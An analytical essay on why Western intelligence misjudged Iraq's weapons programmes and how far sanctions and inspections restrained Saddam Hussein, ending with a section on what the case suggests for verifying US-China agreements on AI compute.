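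Husayn Kamil was about as well placed as a source could be. After defecting in 1995, he told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis could not find out who had spread this false account or why the agencies gave so little weight to what Kamil had actually said. Analysts had reason to be careful because Kamil had spent years lying to inspectors, but much of what he revealed about Iraq's past programmes had proved valuable.

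### Concealment read as proof of weapons

The CIA examined its own reasoning in *Misreading Intentions*, a secret study of January 2006 that the government declassified in part in 2012. In Time's summary, the agency believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. *Misreading Intentions* says that analysts concentrated on the hunt for weapons and thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* Iraq had plenty to hide besides weapons, including its leader's movements and its past crimes.

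In February 2003, Colin Powell told the Security Council about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took this as evidence that Iraq was obstructing the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later military study which concluded that he and the agencies had misunderstood the conversation. A commander might have given that order to hide nerve agents, or because he had none and was afraid of how an inspector would interpret an old document.

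The agencies also blamed Iraqi concealment for their failure to find anything. They wrote in the NIE that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its vigorous deception. In a memo on the supposed biological production units, quoted by Jervis, the CIA reasoned that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". When Saddam agreed in 2002 to let inspectors return, the agencies judged that he did so partly because he was confident of fooling the inspectors.

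Iraq had deceived inspectors on a large scale in the early 1990s. Jervis criticizes analysts for coming to treat continuing deception as a fact instead of a hypothesis. They had not recently caught Iraq in a series of new deceptions, and they did not ask what they would expect to see if the deception had stopped.

### What the smuggling implied

The agencies were right that Iraq was smuggling, and in the late 1990s they made its procurement networks a main target. But they mistakenly treated secret buying as a sign of banned weapons.

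Jervis points out that Iraq typically used front companies to evade the UN even when buying purely legitimate goods. The Energy Department had similarly noted before the war that Iraq could not legally import the tubes even for rockets.

Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it would be less likely if the theory were false. Suppose Iraq was certain to smuggle if it had banned programmes and 95 per cent likely to smuggle if it did not. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Iraq had such programmes should raise that estimate to about 51 per cent after learning of the smuggling.

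What Iraq smuggled was much more informative. The hundreds of missile engines were good evidence of a missile programme, and the agencies were right about missiles. Bulk orders for nerve agent precursors, or for the bearings and casings that centrifuges need, would have been good evidence of chemical or nuclear programmes. The smuggling network showed that import controls might not stop Saddam if he decided to rebuild, but gave little indication of whether he had.

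### How much an empty search should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how far an unsuccessful search should lower belief in hidden weapons. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. An analyst starts out 90 per cent sure that Iraq has stockpiles. If there are none, every search is certain to find nothing. If there are some, each search has a probability *m* of missing them. After four independent searches have found nothing:

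belief in stockpiles = (0.9 × m⁴) ÷ (0.9 × m⁴ + 0.1)

The numerator is the chance that stockpiles existed and all four searches missed them. The denominator is that chance plus the 10 per cent chance that there were no stockpiles.

If a search misses real stockpiles 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all four searches miss them, m⁴, is 0.0016, and belief that they exist falls to about 1 per cent. With a miss rate of 95 per cent, m⁴ is about 0.81 and belief stays near 88 per cent. Two analysts could therefore reason correctly from the same four searches and reach opposite conclusions about whether Iraq had stockpiles, because they disagreed about how good the searches were.

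The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that if stockpiles exist, one failed search does not make the next more likely to fail. This is doubtful for Iraq, because inspectors returned to many of the same places and took leads from the same intelligence agencies. If Iraq had kept its weapons somewhere that was on nobody's list, every search would have failed for the same reason. In the extreme case, four failed searches would be no stronger evidence of disarmament than one.

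An analyst may also be unsure how good Iraq is at hiding weapons. The last row of the table assumes that Iraq's concealment is equally likely to be poor, defeating 20 per cent of searches, or excellent, defeating 95 per cent.

| Assumption about the four searches | Chance that all four miss real stockpiles | Belief in stockpiles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 20% of the time, independently | 0.16% | about 1% |
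| Each misses 20% of the time, but all fail or succeed together | 20% | 64% |
| Each misses 95% of the time, independently | 81% | 88% |
| Concealment is either poor or excellent, at equal odds | 41% | 79% |

In the last case, the analyst's belief in stockpiles falls from 90 to 79 per cent, but the analyst also becomes more than 99 per cent sure that any stockpiles are extremely well hidden. The CIA memo contains similar reasoning about concealment, and that part of it is sound. But belief in stockpiles falls in every row. If a search is certain to find nothing when there are no stockpiles, then finding nothing can leave belief in them almost unchanged but can never increase it.

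The agencies could have defended a high estimate of the chance that a search would miss hidden weapons, given what Iraq had concealed before 1991. But they needed to settle on that estimate before the searches began. Otherwise they could raise it each time a search found nothing, and no number of empty searches would have changed their minds.

### What the inspectors reported in early 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors were finding no stockpiles, but Hans Blix's reports to the Security Council were mixed. On 27 January he said that Iraq was giving inspectors access but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. He neither claimed that Iraq still had banned weapons nor ruled it out, and on 7 March he estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

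Mohamed ElBaradei was clearer about the nuclear programme. He told the Council the same day that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived it, and that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic.

These reports changed few governments' minds about whether Iraq had weapons. Under the Council's rules, gaps in Iraq's accounts still counted against it, so Washington and London could quote Blix's complaints to support their case. American and British analysts may also have thought the inspectors had gone to the wrong places. According to Jervis, the Butler report found that UNMOVIC had time to follow up only about half of the leads Britain gave it, and the United States may not have shared everything it had.

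Governments that opposed the war could welcome the reports without concluding that Iraq had disarmed. The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* observes that many opponents of the war, at home and abroad, shared the mistaken beliefs about Iraq's weapons but thought an invasion was unnecessary.

Some of the negative results should have counted for much more than finding nothing on a routine factory visit. UNMOVIC found nothing at a site that the agencies had considered a key biological weapons facility, and inspectors saw the aluminium tubes being used as rocket parts. In the formula, *m* should have been fairly low in these cases, because the agencies had said in advance what was there. Yet neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions. The Butler committee called the lack of interest in UNMOVIC's results "odd".

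### Whether better analysis would have reached the right answer

Jervis criticises the agencies severely but does not think good analysts would have concluded that Iraq had disarmed. He argues that the most reasonable judgement at the time was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him of a crime.

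Jervis argues that the agencies' view was more plausible than the truth. Saddam had used chemical weapons successfully, he had the money and scientists to make more, and he seemed to have no reason to obstruct inspectors unless he was hiding weapons. The true explanation involved fear, muddle and old secrets. Jervis found nobody who had proposed it before the war, even among the war's opponents, and he doubts that anyone would have believed it.

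Analysts who relied on plausibility were sometimes right. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the story about uranium from Niger mainly because Iraq seemed unlikely to risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". The CIA doubted that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda partly because such an alliance did not fit its view of Saddam. Jervis therefore thinks analysts can't simply stop reasoning from plausibility. They should have told their readers that the case relied much more on Saddam's record than on recent evidence.

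He also thinks that the agencies should have checked which expected signs of weapons programs were missing. Iraq did not seem to be buying the other parts of a centrifuge. Nobody had reported the safety measures that mobile plants handling dangerous germs would have needed. The agencies had tried hard to question Iraqi scientists around the world and had learned little. But CIA officers in the field were unlikely to report that a well-placed person had seen nothing, and when the Senate committee later asked for such evidence, the agencies found it hard to retrieve.

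Jervis's conclusion is more convincing for October 2002 than for March 2003. By then the IAEA had explained what the tubes were for and shown that the Niger documents were forged, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had already judged that the evidence did not establish a revived nuclear programme. A careful analyst could reasonably have gone further and concluded that Iraq probably did not have one. His conclusion is stronger for chemical weapons, because nobody could have ruled out a small stock of old shells, and thousands were later found.

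He also points out that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had active programmes. The Silberman-Robb commission attributed part of the agreement among Western services to their habit of sharing intelligence and even analysis, so this is weaker support than it seems.

Jervis concedes that chance played a large part. He thinks the estimate would have been much less alarming without Curveball and the CIA analyst who championed the centrifuge theory. The agencies would still have suspected Iraq, but they would have had to admit how little they knew about what it was doing.

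### Whether political pressure mattered

Many critics think the agencies told the White House what it wanted to hear. Paul Pillar, the CIA's senior analyst for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, wrote in a 2006 essay, quoted in Truthdig's *Former Top Mideast Analyst*, that the intelligence community's own work "was politicized". *Why U.S. Intelligence Failed, Redux* (Parry, 2006) connected Pillar's criticism with a leaked British record of a July 2002 meeting, at which Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, reported after a visit to Washington that "the intelligence and the facts were being fixed around the policy".

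The Silberman-Robb commission (also known as the WMD Commission) found no analyst who had changed a judgement under pressure. It wrote to the president that the analysts had told him what they believed and "were simply wrong". The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that he and others had looked for politicisation in the estimate and found no evidence of it.

Analysts' denials can't settle whether they gave in to pressure, since few people would admit to it and some might not realise they had. A Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr, who had led an internal CIA review, that the committee couldn't find anyone who had felt pushed. Kerr replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you."

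Jervis relies more on comparisons. The White House pressed the agencies at least as hard to find a working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda as it did over Iraq's weapons, and they refused to say there was one. The CIA had adopted the centrifuge theory by the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure about Iraq. Commanders also took measures to protect their troops from chemical and biological attack, which suggests that officials believed their own warnings.

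He argues that Dearlove's remark was about Iraq's supposed link with al-Qaeda, because British intelligence already agreed with the Americans about the weapons. This is plausible, but the remark could also have been about the weapons, since Dearlove had just said that Washington would justify the war by "the conjunction of terrorism and WMD".

These replies are good evidence against the idea that politicians dictated the main conclusions, but weaker evidence against the idea that politics discouraged doubt. An Energy Department analyst who helped draft the NIE told the commission that there had been no pressure, but also that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus. After the invasion, two analysts there who pressed for corrections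 said they had to leave.

The commission thought this was ordinary bad management, and a 2004 survey offered some support. In it, 17 per cent of the weapons centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's whole analytical branch. But the survey took place more than a year after the invasion, when some of the dissenters had already left.

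Politicians' use of the finished intelligence is a separate question. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2008 that the administration had "misrepresented the intelligence and the threat from Iraq", according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. In Britain, Tony Blair publicised a report that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that it concerned short-range battlefield weapons. The White House had not asked for the NIE and later admitted that the president had not read it. Jervis doubts that a more cautious estimate would have stopped him from going to war, though it might have reduced his support in Congress and in Britain.

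Pressure probably mattered most in the last months before the invasion. The agencies had made their main judgements by then, but they hardly responded to the new evidence arriving every week from inspectors. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking closely once they saw that the United States and Britain were committed to overthrowing Saddam. When one intelligence officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

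## How much of Iraq's restraint the controls explain

Iraq made no chemical weapons after 1991, never restarted its nuclear programme and had given up its biological one by 1996. Yet by 2000 it had the money and the smuggling routes to get much of what the UN had forbidden. The controls may have restrained Iraq by denying it goods, limiting its revenue, making cheating likely to be detected or giving it a reason to abstain.

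The table rates the evidence that each of these effects held back each programme. "Strong" means specific events point to the effect and are hard to explain another way. "Weak" means there is little sign of the effect, or good evidence against it. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Programme | Denial | Revenue limits | Detection | Inducement |
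|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Moderate: Iraq failed to import a carbon-fibre winding machine in 1990, but hardly tested the controls later | Moderate until 1996, weak afterwards | Strong: inspectors exposed the programme in 1991 and removed much of its plant | Moderate: Iraq turned down uranium in 2001 and cited sanctions |
| Chemical | Weak for mustard; untested for nerve agents | Moderate until 1996, when factories were decaying; weak afterwards | Strong in 1991, when Iraq destroyed hidden weapons; moderate until 1998 | Moderate: Iraq could have made mustard within months and did not |
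| Biological | Weak for a small programme, moderate for a large plant | Moderate until 1996, weak afterwards | Strong: exposure in 1995 ended the work at Al Hakam | Moderate in 1995; weak later, when Saddam seems to have lost interest |
| Missile | Weak for components, moderate for complete systems | Weak after 1997, since the engines cost so little | Moderate: work sped up when inspectors left, and they stopped the Al Samud II when they returned | Weak: Iraq broke the range limit while seeking relief |

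There is no strong evidence for denial, partly because a control that nobody tests leaves little evidence of whether it works. Detection has the best record, especially up to 1995. The evidence for inducement is mainly that Iraq did not do things it could have done, which is harder to interpret.

### Where Iraq cheated and where it did not

Iraq's smuggling mainly supplied its army and short-range missiles, both of which the UN partly allowed. It held back from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where a single discovery could have stopped sanctions from being lifted. This is roughly what one would expect if Saddam was weighing the risk to sanctions relief.

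Some testimony suggests that Saddam treated missiles differently from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Huwaysh, the head of Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) that Saddam did not count ballistic missiles as weapons of mass destruction. Saddam reportedly thought that if he satisfied the inspectors about the other weapons, he could bargain with the Security Council over missile ranges. In early 2002 he ordered a missile with a range of 650 to 750 kilometres and wanted it within six months. Later that year Huwaysh told him that the design would reach only 550 kilometres and take three to five years, and Saddam left the room without a word. The ISG found many cases of Saddam ordering the MIC to develop military projects he favoured, but none involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

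Iraq also policed itself to some extent. After Husayn Kamil's defection in 1995, the National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with the inspectors, put representatives in every ministry and state company to report breaches of the UN's resolutions. Huwaysh said these representatives stopped forbidden purchases and research. The MIC came to see the directorate as an obstacle and hid its dual-use imports from it. The directorate also destroyed a propellant mixer that the MIC had rebuilt. Much of this comes from the directorate's head, who had a strong motive to present himself as an honest enforcer. Still, if the government had only been pretending to comply, it would hardly have needed an agency that the MIC had to deceive.

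Four programmes are too few to prove much, though, and they differed in other ways. The missile programme still had factories, staff and legal cover, while bombs and inspectors had wrecked the nuclear programme. Iraq might simply have built whatever was easiest.

Mustard agent is the best test of whether technical difficulty explains Iraq's restraint, because Iraq could have made it within a few months but did not. Fear of losing sanctions relief and a lack of urgency both explain this better. Iraqi leaders saw no immediate danger from Iran after 1998, and they may have decided to wait until they needed the weapon.

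### The case that sanctions worked

George Lopez and David Cortright, sanctions scholars at the University of Notre Dame, made the best-known argument for the controls in a 2004 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Containing Iraq: Sanctions Worked". According to Brown and Titone's summary, *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, Lopez and Cortright credited sanctions with making Iraq accept inspections and winning political concessions, for example over its border with Kuwait. They also argued that sanctions had kept Iraq from rebuilding its defences and had blocked imports vital to banned weapons.

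The claim about inspections is the best supported. Iraq refused long-term monitoring in October 1991 and accepted it only in November 1993, as its economy was failing. A year later it threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council lifted the oil embargo. Lopez told Hayes, in *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?*, that Iraqi officials used to ask whether giving access to a particular site would get the sanctions removed. They evidently treated cooperation as something to trade for oil revenue.

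The claim about imports is only partly right. Hayes goes further than the two scholars' summary and calls the effort to keep weapons out of Iraq "essentially 100 percent effective". That is nearly true of complete banned weapons but plainly untrue of missile parts, since Iraq imported at least 380 engines.

Many Americans were angry in 2004 about the money Saddam had diverted from Oil-for-Food. James Dobbins, a former American assistant secretary of state, replied in *'Oil for Food' Worked* (2004) that the stolen money had been Iraq's to begin with, and that Saddam never got enough of it to defeat the purpose of the sanctions. He called the sanctions among the most successful international sanctions on record.

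Saddam left about $2 billion unspent abroad, and a mustard gas programme would have needed only a small part of it. Dobbins therefore cannot infer from Iraq's lack of banned weapons that the diverted money was too little to pay for them. He is more convincing when he credits sanctions and inspections together, because the inspectors did much of what he praises.

### How close the sanctions were to collapse

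Duelfer's opening message to the Iraq Survey Group's report describes a sanctions system that was breaking down. Iraq had steered its contracts towards countries that could help it. Russian firms received 32 per cent of the Oil-for-Food contracts, and Russia also negotiated a $40 billion agreement to explore Iraqi oil fields, which would start only when sanctions ended. Duelfer wrote that sitting members of the Security Council were "actively violating" its resolutions. The United States tried and failed to stop Iraq exporting oil through Syria. Duelfer recalled that people in the oil business treated the Iraqi oil minister "like a rock star", and hundreds of companies attended the Baghdad trade fair in November 2001.

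British officials saw much the same thing at the time. The Iraq Inquiry quotes a February 2001 assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government. The committee thought that Saddam faced "no economic pressure" to let inspectors back in, that neighbouring states were not enforcing the sanctions, and that most countries wanted the economic sanctions lifted. But it also found a broad consensus for keeping the arms embargo for at least as long as Saddam remained in power. Syria let military goods through despite that consensus.

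The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had nearly escaped the sanctions in practice by late 1999, and was within "striking distance" of importing goods and exporting oil as if they had ended. In the same chapter, it also wrote that Iraq made little overall progress in getting sanctions lifted between December 1998 and November 2002. Both can be true, because trade was becoming freer while the sanctions remained legally in force. Lifting them formally required a Security Council vote, which the United States could veto.

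Saddam twice withheld oil to put pressure on the Security Council over sanctions. He stopped exports in late 1999 to prevent a resolution renewing the sanctions, but the Council passed it. He stopped them again in June 2001 over an American and British plan for narrower "smart sanctions". The price of oil fell by about $2 a barrel between May and July, and he resumed exports in August.

"Striking distance" probably overstates how far the financial controls had weakened. Oil-for-Food took in $17.87 billion in 2000, which went into the UN's account, while Iraq's illicit income was only about $2 billion a year. Saddam could spend the illicit income as he liked, and it was ample for missile parts, but he still did not control most of Iraq's oil money.

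The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed the trend. Iraq had nothing to do with them, but they made the American government much less willing to tolerate an uninspected Iraq. Several ministers urged Saddam to offer condolences, but he refused on the grounds that the United States had never apologised for what Iraqis had suffered. His scientific adviser, Amir al-Sa'adi, said that Saddam still thought the end of sanctions was inevitable as late as the middle of 2002. Duelfer believed that without the attacks Saddam might well still have been in power in 2004.

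Lopez and Cortright disagree with Duelfer less than their conclusions suggest, because sanctions could have done a great deal by 1996 and still have been failing by 2000. The two scholars were explaining what Iraq had in 2003, and they told Hayes that sanctions had been most effective in the first few years after the Gulf War. Duelfer was interested in where Iraq was heading. At a hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), he said he wanted to describe more than "a single point on a trend line".

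They do disagree about imports in the later years, and the captured purchase records support Duelfer's account. His forecast is harder to judge. Trade had been slipping out of UN control for several years, but nobody can know whether the UN would eventually have lost control of all of it.

### Other reasons for Iraq's restraint

Bombing explains some of the restraint usually credited to the controls. The air raids of 1991 and the inspectors together wrecked the nuclear programme, which would have taken many years to rebuild. But the pilots could attack only sites their planners knew about, so Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant, survived the raids. The loss of factories also does not explain why Iraq made no more mustard gas.

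Iraq's economic collapse also restrained it. Sanctions caused part of this collapse, so it is not a wholly separate explanation, but the collapse began before them. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, real output per person fell by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran.

The threat of force mattered most in 1991, when a large army was still in the region, and again in late 2002, when another was gathering and Saddam let the inspectors return. The threat was weaker between those dates. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam expected nothing worse than the four days of bombing in December 1998. He told subordinates that the Americans already had what they wanted in the Gulf and were too afraid of casualties to invade.

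The period from 1999 to the summer of 2001 is the most revealing about what held Saddam back, because no inspectors were in Iraq, money was coming in, smuggled goods were crossing the border and he did not expect an invasion. If inspections, lack of money, import controls or fear of invasion had been essential to restraining him, one would expect him to have restarted a banned programme when that restraint weakened. He sped up his missile work, but the ISG found no restart of the other banned programmes.

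The remaining incentive for restraint was the prospect of being free of sanctions altogether, which the Iraq Survey Group thought any such programme would have put at risk. This differed from the reward the Security Council had offered in 1991. Iraqi leaders had stopped believing in that offer by 1998, the year after President Clinton said that sanctions would last "until the end of time" or as long as Saddam did. But Saddam could still hope that sanctions would break down, as long as Russia, France and Iraq's neighbours had no new scandal to explain away, such as the discovery of a nerve agent plant.

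If this is right, the controls restrained Saddam because he wanted to escape them and thought he was succeeding, so the restraint would have lasted only until he did escape them. It is also possible that he was in no hurry to rebuild the weapons. His first concern was staying in power, and his security services were more useful for that than biological weapons. The evidence cannot show whether he held back out of caution or lack of interest, especially in the case of biological weapons.

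### The evidence that Saddam meant to resume

The value of Iraq's restraint depends on what Saddam would have done once the controls ended. At the October 2004 hearing, John Warner, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put Saddam's "strategic intention" to pursue banned weapons first among the ISG's findings. Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the United States had not gone to war over future intentions. Levin was right about the case the government had made in 2002, but Saddam's intentions still matter for judging the controls.

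The Iraq Survey Group described the strength of its evidence inconsistently. It called the evidence that Saddam had a strategy for keeping the ability to make banned weapons "extensive, yet fragmentary and circumstantial". In the next sentence it claimed "clear evidence" that he intended to resume the weapons programs as soon as sanctions ended. Because there was no written plan, the second claim relies mainly on what his subordinates said.

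Iraqi officials gave different accounts of Saddam's plans for banned weapons. His secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, reported the most direct statements, saying Saddam had told him privately that Iraq would acquire such weapons again after sanctions. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought Saddam would have begun with nuclear weapons but said Saddam never formally stated this. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear programme, expected Saddam to revive everything but said he had never heard him say so explicitly. Jafar also thought that Iraq's only preparation was keeping the scientists in the country. Estimates of how long a revival would take ranged from Aziz's two years to Huwaysh's five.

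Huwaysh remembered a more conditional position. He wrote that Saddam had told senior officials several times that Iraq did not "intend or aspire" to return to its old programmes if the Security Council kept its side of the ceasefire terms, by which Saddam meant a paragraph about ridding the whole Middle East of such weapons. Another minister recalled him repeating the point in 2002. Israel was very unlikely to disarm, so Saddam could have declared himself released from the commitment whenever he liked.

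Two of Saddam's senior officials said that on the second day of the bombing in December 1998 he drafted a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every Security Council decision since the Gulf War. The Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's highest body, approved it that evening. Saddam signed three copies, told everyone present to keep it secret and said that he would announce it one day. He never did, and both officials said they knew of no action taken because of it. The monitoring directorate kept enforcing the rules that the decree had supposedly abolished. The episode is good evidence that Saddam resented his obligations and felt free to drop them, but it is weak evidence of a weapons plan because the order was never sent out.

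Other facts could support either reading. The MIC sponsored about 40 university research projects in 1997 and 3,200 in 2002, and its workforce grew by half in three years, but Iraq would have wanted this growth for conventional arms in any case. In 2001 Saddam asked Huwaysh whether he had any programmes "that I don't know about", which Huwaysh took as a test of his loyalty. Aziz said Saddam repeatedly told ministers to have nothing to do with banned weapons. When an interrogator asked Saddam after his capture whether he would have rebuilt the programmes, he implied only that Iraq would have done what was necessary.

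Duelfer argued that under Saddam a hint could count for as much as an order. He had known many of Saddam's officials for a decade, and his argument is persuasive, but they may also have seen hints where Saddam meant none. Intentions can also change with circumstances. In the 1990s senior Iraqis told Duelfer and others that Iraq might give up its weapons ambitions if it had a security relationship with the United States. Washington never tested this claim, which was easy for them to make.

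Saddam probably wanted to be able to build banned weapons again, and the missile designs make it hard to believe that he had lost all interest in them. The evidence that he had decided to build them is much weaker. It is weakest for biological weapons and strongest for nuclear ones, because several witnesses thought he would have wanted those most.

### Whether containment could have continued

The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, found in its 2016 report that when Britain and the United States invaded in March 2003, there was "no imminent threat" from Saddam and containment "could have been adapted and continued for some time", as quoted by Middle East Eye. It also concluded that diplomacy had not run its course, so the war was not a last resort.

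Some of the evidence the Iraq Inquiry heard, however, suggests that containment was weakening. Sir Peter Ricketts, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee until September 2001, told the Inquiry that the policy "was failing and the rate of failure was accelerating". Tony Blair called it partially successful but said that sanctions were eroding. According to the Inquiry, the British government's public position through the first half of 2002 was that containment was broadly effective and adaptable.

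Ricketts was describing 2000 and 2001, when there were no inspectors and governments were losing interest. Containment was in much better condition by March 2003. The inspectors were back, Iraq was destroying its Al Samud II missiles, and the Goods Review List had replaced much of the old embargo. Duelfer's warning about collapsing sanctions therefore applies mostly to what would have happened without the 11 September attacks, and Chilcot's finding mostly to what would have happened without the invasion.

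Chilcot's conclusion still has a weak point. Iraq had readmitted the inspectors because an army was assembling on its borders, and Duelfer thought such a force could not have stayed there for long. Once it left, Saddam might have obstructed the inspectors again.

The inspectors might also have succeeded. In 1999 the Council had offered to suspend economic sanctions if they reported that Iraq was cooperating on key tasks, which was an easier test than complete disarmament. Iraq could have met it after a few more months of inspections. It would then have recovered its oil income and no longer been restrained by the hope of sanctions relief. Restraining it would have depended on long-term monitoring and on the Council's willingness to act if the monitors found something. The Council had a poor record of acting, but Iraq would have found it much harder to hide a nuclear programme under monitoring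 than in 2000, when it was uninspected. Chilcot's limited claim of "for some time" therefore seems fair.

### What the sanctions cost Iraqis

Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food in 1990 (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*), and the government introduced rationing almost as soon as the embargo began. The war had damaged power stations and water treatment plants, and spare parts were hard to import. Hayes reports that recorded typhoid rose from 11.3 cases per 100,000 people in 1990 to 142 in 1994. Iraq's health ministry later estimated that its funds had fallen by 90 per cent during the decade. Denis Halliday, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, resigned after 13 months and later called the policy genocide. His successor also resigned.

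Joy Gordon, a philosopher at Fairfield University who has written extensively on sanctions, told Hayes that American policymakers would not recognise this destitution as violence because it "doesn't look like violence to us". Her criticism challenges the usual defence of sanctions, that they disarmed Iraq peacefully and so compare well with the invasion. If sanctions were themselves a form of violence, that comparison leaves out most of the victims.

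The number of deaths caused by sanctions is seriously disputed. In 1995 a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that they had killed as many as 576,000 children. When a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright about a figure of half a million the next year, she answered that "the price is worth it". A UNICEF survey in 1999 seemed to confirm deaths on that scale, but other estimates vary widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths of children under five between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. Richard Garfield, a public health researcher, estimated 350,000.

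Later surveys undermined the higher figures. Dyson (2009), in *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with two newer ones, neither of which showed a sharp rise in child deaths in the early 1990s. In 2017 he and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier numbers. In a statement, their university, LSE (2017), called the reported near-doubling of child mortality a "masterful fraud" designed to get sanctions lifted. It said there was no evidence of unusually high rates at any time between 1991 and 2003.

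The campaign group Geneva International Centre for Justice rejected this in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, writing that Iraqis had held funeral processions for their children almost daily. Some of those processions were staged, according to a Baghdad taxi driver in a 2002 BBC documentary cited by the Iraq Survey Group. He said that officials kept the bodies of children who had died months before and brought them out for mass parades.

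The later surveys are more believable, since two of them agree and Saddam's government had an obvious motive to inflate the death count. They don't prove that sanctions were harmless. Child mortality in Iraq stayed about twice as high as in neighbouring countries, and it might have fallen without sanctions. The surveys also don't cover hunger, illness and lost schooling among children who lived. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, a 2025 comparison of many countries, found that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does. The effect was strongest for sanctions imposed by single states, especially the United States, so the finding may not apply to a UN embargo.

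Saddam made the suffering under sanctions worse. British intelligence noted in 2001 that Iraq had been slow to follow UN advice on food even though it had the money, and judged that Saddam needed his people to suffer to support his campaign against sanctions. The hardship helped weaken the controls by winning him sympathy abroad.

When Hayes asked Lopez and Cortright whether it had been worth it, Lopez said that they had cared more about the inspections than the sanctions, but had been convinced that only the sanctions kept the inspections going. They had argued for freeing ordinary trade and blocking only military goods. That would have spared Iraqi civilians a great deal of hardship, but it would also have given Saddam most of what he wanted in advance and left the Security Council with much less to offer him for staying disarmed.

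## What the Iraq case suggests for judging compliance with AI agreements

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and start a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

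Neither agreement gives an inspector much to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries agree on more, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word. Iraq is a useful case for designing such a system because inspectors and intelligence agencies badly underestimated its weapons programs at some times and badly overestimated them at others.

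### What there would be to check

Developers build a large AI model through a training run, a long calculation on specialised chips that adjusts the model until it performs well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call AI work large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They focus on such work because it carries particular risks and checking it would not intrude on ordinary computers.

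An agreement could limit the chips a country has, the training runs it carries out or the uses it makes of finished models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach, a "compute threshold" above which a violation becomes possible. Governments could set it as a total number of operations, which limits a training run, or as operations per second, which limits a collection of chips. The two are related:

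operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A cap on the number of chips slows a large training run but doesn't rule it out. In an invented but plausible example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same rate, 2,000 chips could do this in 450 days. Inspectors therefore can't enforce a cap on the size of training runs unless they know how long the chips worked.

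Rules on use are harder to specify. Baker and colleagues give examples such as testing a model for dangers to international security before its wide release, or halting work on a model while the risk is unmanageable. They treat writing rules that would reduce the danger as a separate, unsolved problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. This is a stronger objection to limits on what models can do than to limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

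### How inspectors would check it

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to verify that a party's declared uses of its chips are accurately described. They also have to verify that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. A server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Inspectors could also visit data centres to count the chips and look for tampering. *How to Catch a GPU* covers chip tracking, inspections and export controls, but leaves out consumer graphics chips and does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

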